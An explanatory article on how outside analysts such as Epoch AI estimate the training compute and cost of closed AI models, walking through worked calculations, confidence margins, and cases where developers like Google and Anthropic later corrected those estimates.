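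DeepSeek could plausibly be anywhere in the table. It published new methods, which suggests a lot of experimentation, but it had far fewer chips than OpenAI and less room for waste. Only DeepSeek's records could narrow the range. Morrison and colleagues suggest a modest disclosure that would help, in which each developer states how many times the cost of the final run it spent on development. Ai2 worked this out for a project with at least six stages and four released versions, so a company that keeps track of its chips should be able to do it too.

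## How do outsiders estimate the compute of a closed model?

Even if a developer truthfully reports that it spent five times the cost of the final training run on development, readers still need to know how much compute that run used. The leading laboratories rarely publish this figure, so most discussion of their models relies on outside estimates. The best known come from Epoch AI, whose research the UK government and Stanford University's AI Index cite.

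When Epoch AI knows a model's design and the amount of training data, it calculates the number of training operations from them. Otherwise, it estimates compute from the chips used and the length of the training run. If those are secret too, it infers compute from the model's test scores. Each fallback requires more assumptions. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its large open model of 2024, for anyone to try all three methods on it.

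### Counting the operations

This method needs the number of active parameters, the number of training tokens and the number of times the developer went through the data. Multiplying them together and then by 6 gives the training compute. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and that it trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

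Meta's own total is 3.8 × 10^25. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Meta probably used the same formula.

The formula assumes that every active parameter takes part in the arithmetic, which isn't quite true. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper from Google, described the first transformer, the design behind today's language models. The model had 213 million parameters and was trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, but Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in a table that the model uses to turn words into numbers, which it looks up without any multiplication. In a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, that table is less than 1 per cent of the parameters, so the error hardly matters.

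Using the wrong parameter count causes a much larger error. Putting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters into the formula, instead of the 37 billion active ones, would overstate its compute by a factor of about 18. Outsiders usually don't know a closed model's total or active parameter count, or how many tokens the developer trained it on.

Reinforcement learning is a growing problem for the method because the answers the model learns from are not in the pretraining dataset. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, took less than 10 per cent as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. Leaving out that training would be a small error. But compute for reasoning training has since grown about tenfold every three to five months, so a count that covers only pretraining could now miss a large part of the total.

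### Working from chips and time

The hardware method needs the type and number of chips, the length of the run, the number format and the utilisation. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B and a utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. With 40 per cent, the calculation is:

1. 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
2. At a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, the chips could have done 1.11 × 10^26 FLOP.
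3. At 40 per cent of that, they did about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

This estimate is about a sixth higher than Meta's total. Meta measured utilisation while the chips were working, but the GPU-hours probably include time when they weren't. Over one 54-day period, the run stopped 466 times, mostly because of faults, and Meta put effective training time at just over 90 per cent. Subtracting a tenth of the GPU-hours for lost time lowers the estimate to 4.0 × 10^25, within about 5 per cent of Meta's figure. Some of the hours may also have gone to post-training.

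An outsider who knew the GPU-hours but not the utilisation would have to assume the usual 30 to 50 per cent, and would get a range of 3.3 to 5.6 × 10^25, which is still useful. Not knowing the number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical-data model for one week on one V100 chip. They didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix circuits, and Epoch AI calculates that these missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

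With the most secretive developers, even the number of chips is a guess. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI used these inputs:

| Input for GPT-4.5 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of the run, in days | 90 | 165 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

Epoch's researchers think each true value has a 10 per cent chance of being below the low figure and the same chance of being above the high one. They based the number of chips on a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, using satellite images and another outside estimate. They think the run probably began in May and ended in September.

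Values near the middle, 63,000 chips for 122 days, give about 185 million GPU-hours. That is 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation and the 16-bit peak speed, and would cost $370 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Taking every low value and 30 per cent utilisation gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, while taking every high value and 50 per cent gives 7 × 10^26. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so the true figure is probably well inside that range. All of these estimates assume that OpenAI trained the model in that cluster and used most of it.

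Sometimes outsiders know only what a training run cost. They can divide that cost by the hourly rental price of a chip to get GPU-hours, then calculate the compute as before. Epoch AI estimated the compute of the French model Mistral Large this way, using prices from the cloud company Scaleway. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only Anthropic's remark that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". It estimated the compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range, largely because "few" is imprecise.

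### Inferring compute from test scores

Developers that hide everything about a training run still publish test scores, and others can test the model themselves. Models trained with more compute generally score higher, so a score is weak evidence of how much compute the developer used. Epoch AI turns scores into an estimate as follows:

1. It collects models with known training compute, such as Llama 3, and their scores on many benchmarks. These are standard tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions.
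2. For each benchmark it plots scores against compute and fits an S-shaped curve. Scores are low for small models, rise steeply in the middle and level off near the maximum.
3. It finds the closed model's score on the curve and reads off the compute that a reference model would need to reach it.
4. It repeats this for every benchmark and takes the median of the answers.
5. Where it knows something about the developer's hardware, it can combine that with the result.

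The third step is easier to follow with an example. Suppose the curve for some test is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.5 × (x − 24.5)))

where x is the logarithm of the compute, so that x = 25 means 10^25 FLOP. Solving for x gives

x = 24.5 + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ 1.5

Raising the score from 70 to 80 per cent then raises the compute estimate from 1.2 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, while raising it from 95 to 97 per cent raises the estimate from 2.9 × 10^26 to 6.6 × 10^26. The estimate more than doubles in both cases, though the second increase is only two points. A few badly worded questions could shift a score by that much, so a test on which the best models score near 100 per cent is of little use for estimating their compute.

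A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes the closed developer is as efficient as the developers of the reference models. Suppose a laboratory has found better methods and needs only 10^25 FLOP to reach a score that took the reference developers 3 × 10^25. The curve gives 3 × 10^25, three times the true figure. Adding more benchmarks doesn't help, because an efficient developer beats the curve on most of them, so the median estimate is also too high. The error grows as the gap in age between the closed model and the reference models widens. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year, as SemiAnalysis reported, a model one year newer than the reference models will appear to have used four times its true compute.

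Epoch's researchers took some precautions against this. They used only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, since the closed models were probably more efficient too. They gave no figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it came out later than the models they had estimated from scores. They also excluded reasoning models such as o1, which get part of their performance from working longer on each answer.

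They also tested the method by hiding the compute of a known model, estimating it from the scores and comparing the two:

| Hidden model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

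The average error across all the tests was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. DeepSeek-V2 has the largest error in the table, in the direction expected for a developer known for its efficiency. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was close, but the method used data from the other Llama models. When the researchers hid the whole Llama 3 family, the estimate for the largest model was still close, at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the one for the 70-billion-parameter version was three times too high.

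These tests may overstate the method's accuracy because they were limited to models whose compute is known, and the developers that hide their compute often have the most valuable unpublished techniques. Test questions in a model's training data can also raise its scores, and therefore the compute estimate, without any extra compute.

Estimates from benchmark scores can also be too low if a large run produces a disappointing model. The same list from Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to estimate GPT-4.5's compute at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The middle values for its chips and training time give about four times as much. Transformer quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, as believing that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. If so, GPT-4.5's scores would make its training run look smaller than it was. The hardware estimate is more reliable here because it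 doesn't depend on how well the model turned out.

### How wide are the margins?

Errors in compute estimates multiply, so Epoch AI gives its margins as factors. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, since June 2024 each confidence label has stood for a 90 per cent interval, meaning that the true value should lie inside it nine times out of ten. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, an interactive chart of the database, gives the definitions as of November 2026:

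| Label | True value within a factor of | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer's own technical details |
| Likely | 10 | A detailed leak, an engineer's remarks on a podcast, the size of a data centre |
| Speculative | about 31 | The compute of other models with similar abilities |

Each factor applies in both directions, so the ranges are wider than they may sound. A "Speculative" estimate of 10^25 covers about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, a thousandfold range. Even a "Confident" estimate has an upper limit about ten times its lower one. A missing utilisation figure alone doesn't take an estimate out of the "Confident" band, since assuming 40 per cent when the true figure is 30 or 50 changes the result by much less than a factor of three.

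Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, because the figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP relies on second-hand reports of the chips used and the length of training. Taken literally, that label means the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the leaked figures of about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days are right, however, the range is far smaller. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation the run used between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the leak is accurate. Under the newer definitions, an estimate based on a detailed leak would normally count as "Likely", which would put GPT-4 between 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The label also covers the model's parameters and dataset size where the database gives them, and it reflects the least certain of these values,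 so the compute estimate may be more certain than its label indicates.

The precision of outside estimates varies widely between developers. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It marked nine of the estimates as high-precision, none of them for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For eight models it gave no number, only reasons to think they were above that threshold. Another 22 models were probably below it, but the researchers could not confidently rule them out.

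### Did GPT-5 take less compute than GPT-4.5?

Outsiders can sometimes say which of two models took more compute without having a good figure for either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less compute to train than its predecessor. Many people had assumed that GPT-5 was OpenAI's largest run yet, because each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before.

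The argument starts from a change in training methods. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then new reinforcement learning techniques made additional post-training far more productive, so a developer could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In the article's example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training achieve the same performance as $200 million and $2 million did before, at about a ninth of the total cost.

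This explains how OpenAI could have beaten GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it wouldn't have applied the new techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5 to get an even better one. According to the article, OpenAI didn't have time. Reinforcement learning on a large model takes many experiments and a lot of carefully designed training material. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI probably put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model and released that.

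The available information about OpenAI's chips fits this account. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP, the size the old pattern implied for GPT-5, would take at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments, so a run that large is very unlikely. But GPT-4.5 was also well below 10^27 FLOP, so the chip count doesn't show which of the two models took more compute.

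The weakest part of the argument is the amount of post-training. At the article's illustrative prices, GPT-5's post-training would have had to grow about ninetyfold, from $2 million to $180 million, for its total to match GPT-4.5's. The article also cites an estimate that developers can increase this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, ninetyfold growth takes about eight months, and GPT-5 came out some eleven months after the new techniques appeared. The conclusion that GPT-5's total was lower therefore depends on the claim that OpenAI lacked the data and experiments to go so fast, which is plausible but could only be confirmed by OpenAI.

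Which model took more compute also depends on what is counted. The comparison covers only final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. The article also leaves open whether a larger model's training should count towards a smaller model's total if the developer used the larger one to write training material for the smaller one. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 this way for GPT-5, a definition that counted such training would give GPT-5 the larger total, because it would include GPT-4.5's training.

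The dollar figures in the article are less reliable than its ranking. The main text uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining, while a footnote says the model probably cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, at around $500 million. The middle values for chips, days and price give $370 million. An estimate based on this evidence probably can't be more precise than "a few hundred million dollars."

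### From operations to dollars

The most thorough attempt to estimate the cost of closed models is the 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues. They calculated both the amortised cost and the rental-price cost of final training runs, and for four models they also estimated the full development cost, including research staff. They normally used the rental rate for a three-year commitment, because quotes they requested from cloud companies showed that actual prices can be well below the public ones.

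One study estimated that the amortised cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices instead gave a factor of 2.5. The study covers 41 models, none later than 2023, so it predates the change that reasoning models made to where developers spend their compute.

Cottier and colleagues extended the trend, starting from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023, and concluded that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Over almost four years, the margin of error on the growth rate changes the result greatly. The same calculation gives about $560 million if costs grow by a factor of 2.0 a year, and $2.3 billion if they grow by a factor of 2.9.

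Their estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend, because an error that affects every model equally, such as a price that is always too high, doesn't change the growth rate. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* had already published estimates based on rental prices, which it produced together with Epoch AI. For the two most expensive models of the time, the two sets of figures differ considerably:

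| Final training run | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index, rental prices | $78 million | $191 million |
| Cottier and colleagues, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million | $30 million |
| 90 per cent range of the amortised estimate | $12–160 million | $6–150 million |

For GPT-4, the rental figure is about twice the amortised one, which is the usual ratio in the study. For Gemini Ultra, it is more than six times the amortised one, and Gemini Ultra cost more than GPT-4 by the rental figures but less by the amortised ones. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra took over twice as much compute as GPT-4, so the amortised figures imply that Google paid less than a third as much per operation as OpenAI did.

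Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and rents them out but doesn't sell them, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 cost Google about $2,200 based on manufacturing costs, or about $12,100 based on a comparison with Nvidia chips of similar performance. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200. Rental prices include Google's profit, which Google doesn't pay when it trains its own models. The Index's $191 million is therefore a fair estimate of what training Gemini Ultra would have cost an outsider, but probably far more than it cost Google. The researchers know the chip cost only to within a factor of about four, so the data don't show whether Google spent less than OpenAI.

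Full development costs require even more guesswork. To estimate staff costs, Cottier and colleagues started from the contributors listed in each model's technical paper, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. For GPT-4, they assumed that each person had spent between 5 and 80 per cent of their time on the project, with a median of 20 per cent. They put typical annual pay, including shares and overheads, at $330,000. For GPT-4, that comes to the equivalent of about 57 full-time staff and $19 million a year. A median of 40 per cent would have doubled staff costs. Staff made up 49 per cent of Gemini Ultra's cost, the highest share of the four models in this part of the study, but the researchers suspect that this is too high because Google's list is very long and they had to guess how little many of the people on it had contributed.

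### The largest models of 2026

The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is now for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data, a research group at the University of Oxford that publishes charts of long-term trends, put it at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in December, without a margin. The three confidence bands would give the following ranges:

| Band | Range for GPT-6 Astra (FLOP) |
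|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3 | 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 9 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^27 |
| Within a factor of about 31 | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^28 |

Since OpenAI no longer publishes the details that the narrowest band normally requires, one of the two wider bands is probably more appropriate. On H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 650 million GPU-hours and cost $1.8 billion at the October 2026 transaction price. Newer chips do more operations per dollar, so OpenAI may well have paid much less. A tenfold error in the compute estimate would cause a tenfold error in the cost estimate.

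The error margins also make it hard to say which model took the most compute to train. Epoch AI had named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is less than twice that, and even the "Confident" band allows a larger error than this for a single model. GPT-6 Astra probably used more compute, but the two estimates alone are weak evidence that it did.

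The compute of Anthropic's largest models is even harder to estimate, because the company's stated limit of 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, applies to most of its 2026 models but perhaps not to these. In the comments under backslashN's post, Nesov points out that the statement would still be true if the company's top models, Mythos and Fable, had taken more, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too.

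About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, and Our World in Data notes that many of these are the newest leading models. Our World in Data also reports that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. That rate comes only from models with a figure, so for the most recent years it depends heavily on which developers still disclose enough for an estimate.

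## How accurate have outside estimates proved?

Outsiders can test an estimate only when the developer later discloses the true figure, or at least a limit on it. Developers rarely do this, and a limit is more common than a total. In the clearest cases, including three from Anthropic's accounts, the estimates compare with the later disclosures like this:

| What outsiders estimated | Estimate | What the developer later disclosed | Error |
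|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions from one of Google's model searches | 284 tonnes of CO₂ | 3.2 tonnes | 88 times too high |
| Training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10^26 FLOP or more | Less than 10^26 | Too high, by an unknown amount |
| Pretraining compute of Anthropic's Opus 4 series | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Less than 10^26 for most models released in 2026 | At least 3 times too high, if the statement covers these models |
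| Anthropic's compute spending, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7% too low |
| Anthropic's compute spending, first half of 2026 | about $9 billion | $8.945 billion | Less than 1% too high |
| Anthropic's total expenses, 2025 | $9.7 billion | More than $12.6 billion | At least 23% too low |

The spending estimates were much more accurate than the others because Epoch AI started from figures that reporters had obtained from people who knew the company's finances. Outsiders estimating compute had to work from chips, prices and test scores.

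All three estimates of emissions or compute were too high, but outsiders can also guess too low. In April 2023 Wired reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train and said it had cost more. A year later, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the final training run cost $40 million. Their estimate passes $100 million only when it includes experiments and staff. Altman didn't explain what he was counting, so the $40 million estimate could be less than half the true figure or about right.

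### An 88-fold error

In 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, estimated the energy behind several language models in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. One was Google's Evolved Transformer, a translation model. Google's researchers had found its design with an automated search that trained many candidate designs and kept the best. They reported that the search took 979 million training steps, but not how much electricity it used. Strubell and colleagues filled the gap as follows:

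1. Google had reported that the finished model took 10 hours to train for 300,000 steps on one TPU core. At that rate, 979 million steps take about 32,600 hours.
2. They converted this into 274,000 hours on a server with eight Nvidia P100 chips, whose power use they could measure.
3. Such a server draws about 1.5 kilowatts. With a typical allowance for cooling and other overheads, the search would have used about 656,000 kilowatt-hours.
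4. At the average carbon intensity of American electricity, that is about 284 tonnes of CO₂.

News stories compared this to the lifetime emissions of five cars. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues at Google replied in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the search had emitted 3.2 tonnes. The search had tested scaled-down versions of the model, which needed 18.7 times less computation than step 1 assumes. The remaining factor of almost 5 came from Google's cleaner electricity and from chips and a data centre that were more efficient than those in the estimate.

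Many readers then made a second mistake by treating the figure for the search as the figure for training the model it found. Patterson later wrote that training the Evolved Transformer took 120 TPU-hours, cost about $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms of CO2 equivalent. Anyone who quoted 284 tonnes for training the model overstated its emissions by a factor of about 120,000.

Strubell and colleagues calculated correctly from the numbers Google had published, but they lacked a detail that was obvious to the people who ran the search. The missing detail caused a larger error than all their assumptions about hardware and electricity. People who estimate the compute of closed models today have much less to work with, since the leading laboratories don't publish the number of training steps either. Patterson and colleagues drew a similar lesson and recommended that researchers themselves publish the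 energy use of their large projects.

### Anthropic corrects a writer

In early 2025, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of the first of a new generation of much larger models. After Anthropic contacted him, Mollick wrote in a note reposted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that, according to the company, the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

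The cost alone would not have ruled out 10^26 FLOP. "A few tens of millions" could mean $40 million, which buys about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at $4 per H100-hour, with 16-bit numbers and 30 per cent utilisation. It could also mean $80 million, which buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour, with 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation. Anthropic's direct remark about compute rules out the top of that range.

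Epoch AI calculated its estimate for this model, 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, from Anthropic's remark about the cost. So although the estimate fits what Anthropic told Mollick, the agreement is no evidence that outsiders can estimate such models' compute accurately.

Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger. People who believed this had good reason to guess high for later models. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet took around 3 × 10^25 FLOP, near the middle of Epoch AI's range, a later model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used at most about three times as much compute.

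### What Anthropic said in December 2026

Anthropic made a much broader correction on 4 December 2026. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train and that public estimates were typically too high. Anthropic added that in many cases the models had used "considerably less". McCandlish posted the same claim on X that day and, as quoted in backslashN's thread, added that some of these models had advanced the frontier.

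Neither of them gave a total for any model or explained how Anthropic counts. backslashN reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, and so reinforcement learning. That makes the limit stricter than it would be for pretraining alone, which is what most outside estimates cover.

"Most" leaves room for important exceptions, because a small model such as Haiku 5.5 counts as much towards it as Anthropic's largest. The phrase about the frontier means that the models below the limit weren't all small, but Anthropic didn't say which models it meant. Vladimir Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26 FLOP, Opus 5.0 possibly was too, and Mythos, Fable and Opus 5.5 are the likely exceptions. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so a statement about models released in 2026 doesn't strictly apply to it.

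The counting method could make a large difference, because developers no longer train every model from scratch. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with additional training, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5. If Anthropic counts only the additional training for each new version, or leaves out the training of a teacher model, several models could be well below the limit even though the total computation behind them is above it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, Kaplan said that huge amounts of compute still go into experiments and synthetic training data. A developer can leave most of that out of a model's total without breaking any common rule.

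Kaplan attributes the high estimates to better algorithms, which he says have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. Anyone who infers compute from test scores would therefore be expected to overestimate it. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he concedes that he can't see their data. If he is right, estimates for Claude models would be further off than those for other companies' models, and a single correction factor would not work for every outside estimate.

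The gap may grow. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without slowing its research or exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run.

Careful estimates could still have been within their stated margins of error, even if Anthropic's statements are accurate. Epoch AI's "Likely" label allows an error of a factor of 10 in either direction, so an estimate of 3 × 10^26 for a model that took 9 × 10^25 would be well within that range. But if the estimates had no bias, about half of them should be too low. Anthropic says most were too high, which would mean the central values were biased upward.

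### How one analyst changed his numbers

Nesov had estimated that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and he has explained in unusual detail why he now thinks this was too high. He had pictured a run on about 50,000 H100s using 8-bit numbers. With 40 per cent utilisation and 90 days of training, both assumed here for illustration, the hardware formula gives

50,000 × 7.8 million seconds × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

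He had no direct evidence of the number format and inferred it from Nvidia's plans for Rubin, a newer generation of chips. Rubin runs 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while older chips run only twice as fast. He reasoned that Nvidia would be unlikely to design a chip that way unless its customers trained in 8-bit. This is a sensible inference about the industry, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic did with older chips a year or two earlier.

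After Anthropic's statement, Nesov worked out what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of his estimate. If Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, the peak speed would halve. If it also used half as many chips, the total would fall to about 8 × 10^25, which is below 10^26, with the same run length and utilisation.

He then had to change the model's size, because compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. At his old ratio of 120 tokens per parameter, a quarter of the compute means half the active parameters, or 325 billion instead of 650 billion. But he had chosen the larger size partly because it fitted the profit margin he believed Anthropic had. A model half as large should cost about half as much to run, so at Anthropic's prices the margin would be higher than he believed.

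Lower utilisation when serving customers would solve this problem, since chips that do less useful work per hour make each answer more expensive. The cost per token is roughly proportional to active parameters divided by utilisation, so Nesov's options compare as follows:

| Option | Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Utilisation when serving | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
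| Original estimate | 650 billion | 120 | 65% | 1.0 |
| Half-size model | 325 billion | 120 | 30% | 1.1 |
| Nesov's new guess | 450 billion | 60 | 40% | 1.1 |

He chose the last of the three options, which spreads the correction over several assumptions. With 60 tokens per parameter, a larger model fits into the same compute, and its utilisation can be closer to his original figure. All three options fit the prices about equally well, so the prices can't show which is right. They couldn't confirm the original estimate either.

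Nesov's revision also lowered his estimates for models Anthropic has yet to train. He had expected the company's next large pretraining run, now due to start in January 2027, to take about 6 × 10^27 FLOP with 8-bit numbers. He now expects about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, again a quarter of the earlier figure. An analyst's estimates for successive models often share assumptions such as the number format, and so do estimates by different analysts who read each other's work. Several estimates that agree may therefore rest on only one piece of evidence.

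It isn't certain that Nesov's first estimate was wrong, because Anthropic has never given a figure for any Opus 4 model. He changed it because "most" would be hard to satisfy if all of those models exceeded the limit. His estimate covered only the initial training, whereas Anthropic's limit includes post-training, so if the limit does apply, he was too high by somewhat more than a factor of three.

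### Can the corrections be trusted?

Anthropic and Google corrected outside estimates with figures that no outside party had checked. An "error" in a compute estimate in the table above is therefore the difference between an outsider's calculation and the company's own figure. Only the spending figures have better support, and they are partly unaudited.

Patterson and colleagues' correction is easier to check than Anthropic's. They gave a reason for each factor in their 88-fold reduction, and other specialists could judge whether a search of that kind would use scaled-down models. Anthropic gave only a limit, without a calculation that others could repeat.

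A low figure makes Anthropic's researchers look exceptionally good, which helps a company about to go public. It also supports Anthropic's argument that legislators should pay less attention to the size of single training runs. But McCandlish combined the disclosure with a proposal that would put more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, and he accepted that it would help competitors. A false statement would also be risky while the company's share listing is under scrutiny. On balance, the claim is probably true as worded, but the wording gives Anthropic a lot of freedom over which models to include and what to count.

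Developers also choose which estimates to correct. Google had been criticised over a published emissions figure that it said was far too high, so it had a strong reason to reply. A company whose model took three times as much compute as people believed would look inefficient if it said so, and would probably keep quiet. The known corrections may therefore make outsiders look more prone to overestimate than they are. This applies less to Anthropic's statement, which was about public estimates of its models in general.

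METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal compute data and could probably judge whether the statement is accurate, but Anthropic controlled which non-public details they could publish. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, so that they can monitor how much of its research AI carries out, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. These measures don't include the compute used for each model, but evaluators who could see how Anthropic divides its compute might still be able to tell whether a run above 10^26 FLOP had taken place.

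### Why the loss curves don't settle it

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A lower loss, like a higher test score, can come from more computation or better methods.

A rough calculation shows how little the curves reveal. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that, if a developer keeps its methods the same, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. To compare two models, one divides the older model's loss by the newer one's and raises the result to the power 20. According to 机器之心, the loss was 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.237 for Fable 5.2:

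(0.279 ÷ 0.237)^20 ≈ 26

With unchanged methods, Fable 5.2 would have needed about 26 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the middle of Epoch AI's range, Fable 5.2 would have needed almost 9 × 10^26. It may have taken that much and be one of the exceptions to Anthropic's statement, or it may have taken less than 10^26 because Anthropic's methods had become at least nine times as efficient. The loss values fit both explanations. The exponent relating loss to compute is also uncertain, since Kaplan and colleagues measured it on much smaller models and other text. An exponent of −0.06 would lower the factor of 26 to 15, and −0.04 would raise it to 59.

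Nesov runs into the same difficulty when he reads the curves. He thinks the loss of Opus 5.5 shows that Anthropic had found new methods that improved the model as much as roughly tripling its compute would have. But to conclude this, he has to assume roughly how much compute was used to train the model, which is what outsiders want to know.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which Anthropic's limit of 10^26 FLOP includes. The figures that 机器之心 takes from Kaplan's charts show how much this omits. The last column is an index that Anthropic calculates from many capability tests:

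| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, although OpenAI gave o1 additional training that raised its index by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but a lower index. An estimate based only on loss would leave out all the compute that went into o1's reasoning.

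The two companies' values can't be compared because OpenAI measured loss on a sample of its own code and Anthropic used different data, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* points out. The gap between 0.279 and 0.904 therefore doesn't show that Claude is better at predicting text. OpenAI's own curve may not be consistent over time either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have adjusted for a change in how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports researcher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data.

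A developer can also change the loss without changing the amount of computation much. Kaplan gives the example of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining, and a different schedule can make the loss look worse while the finished model, after reinforcement learning, performs just as well. He raises this as an objection to using loss as a safety limit, but it is equally a problem for anyone calculating compute from loss.

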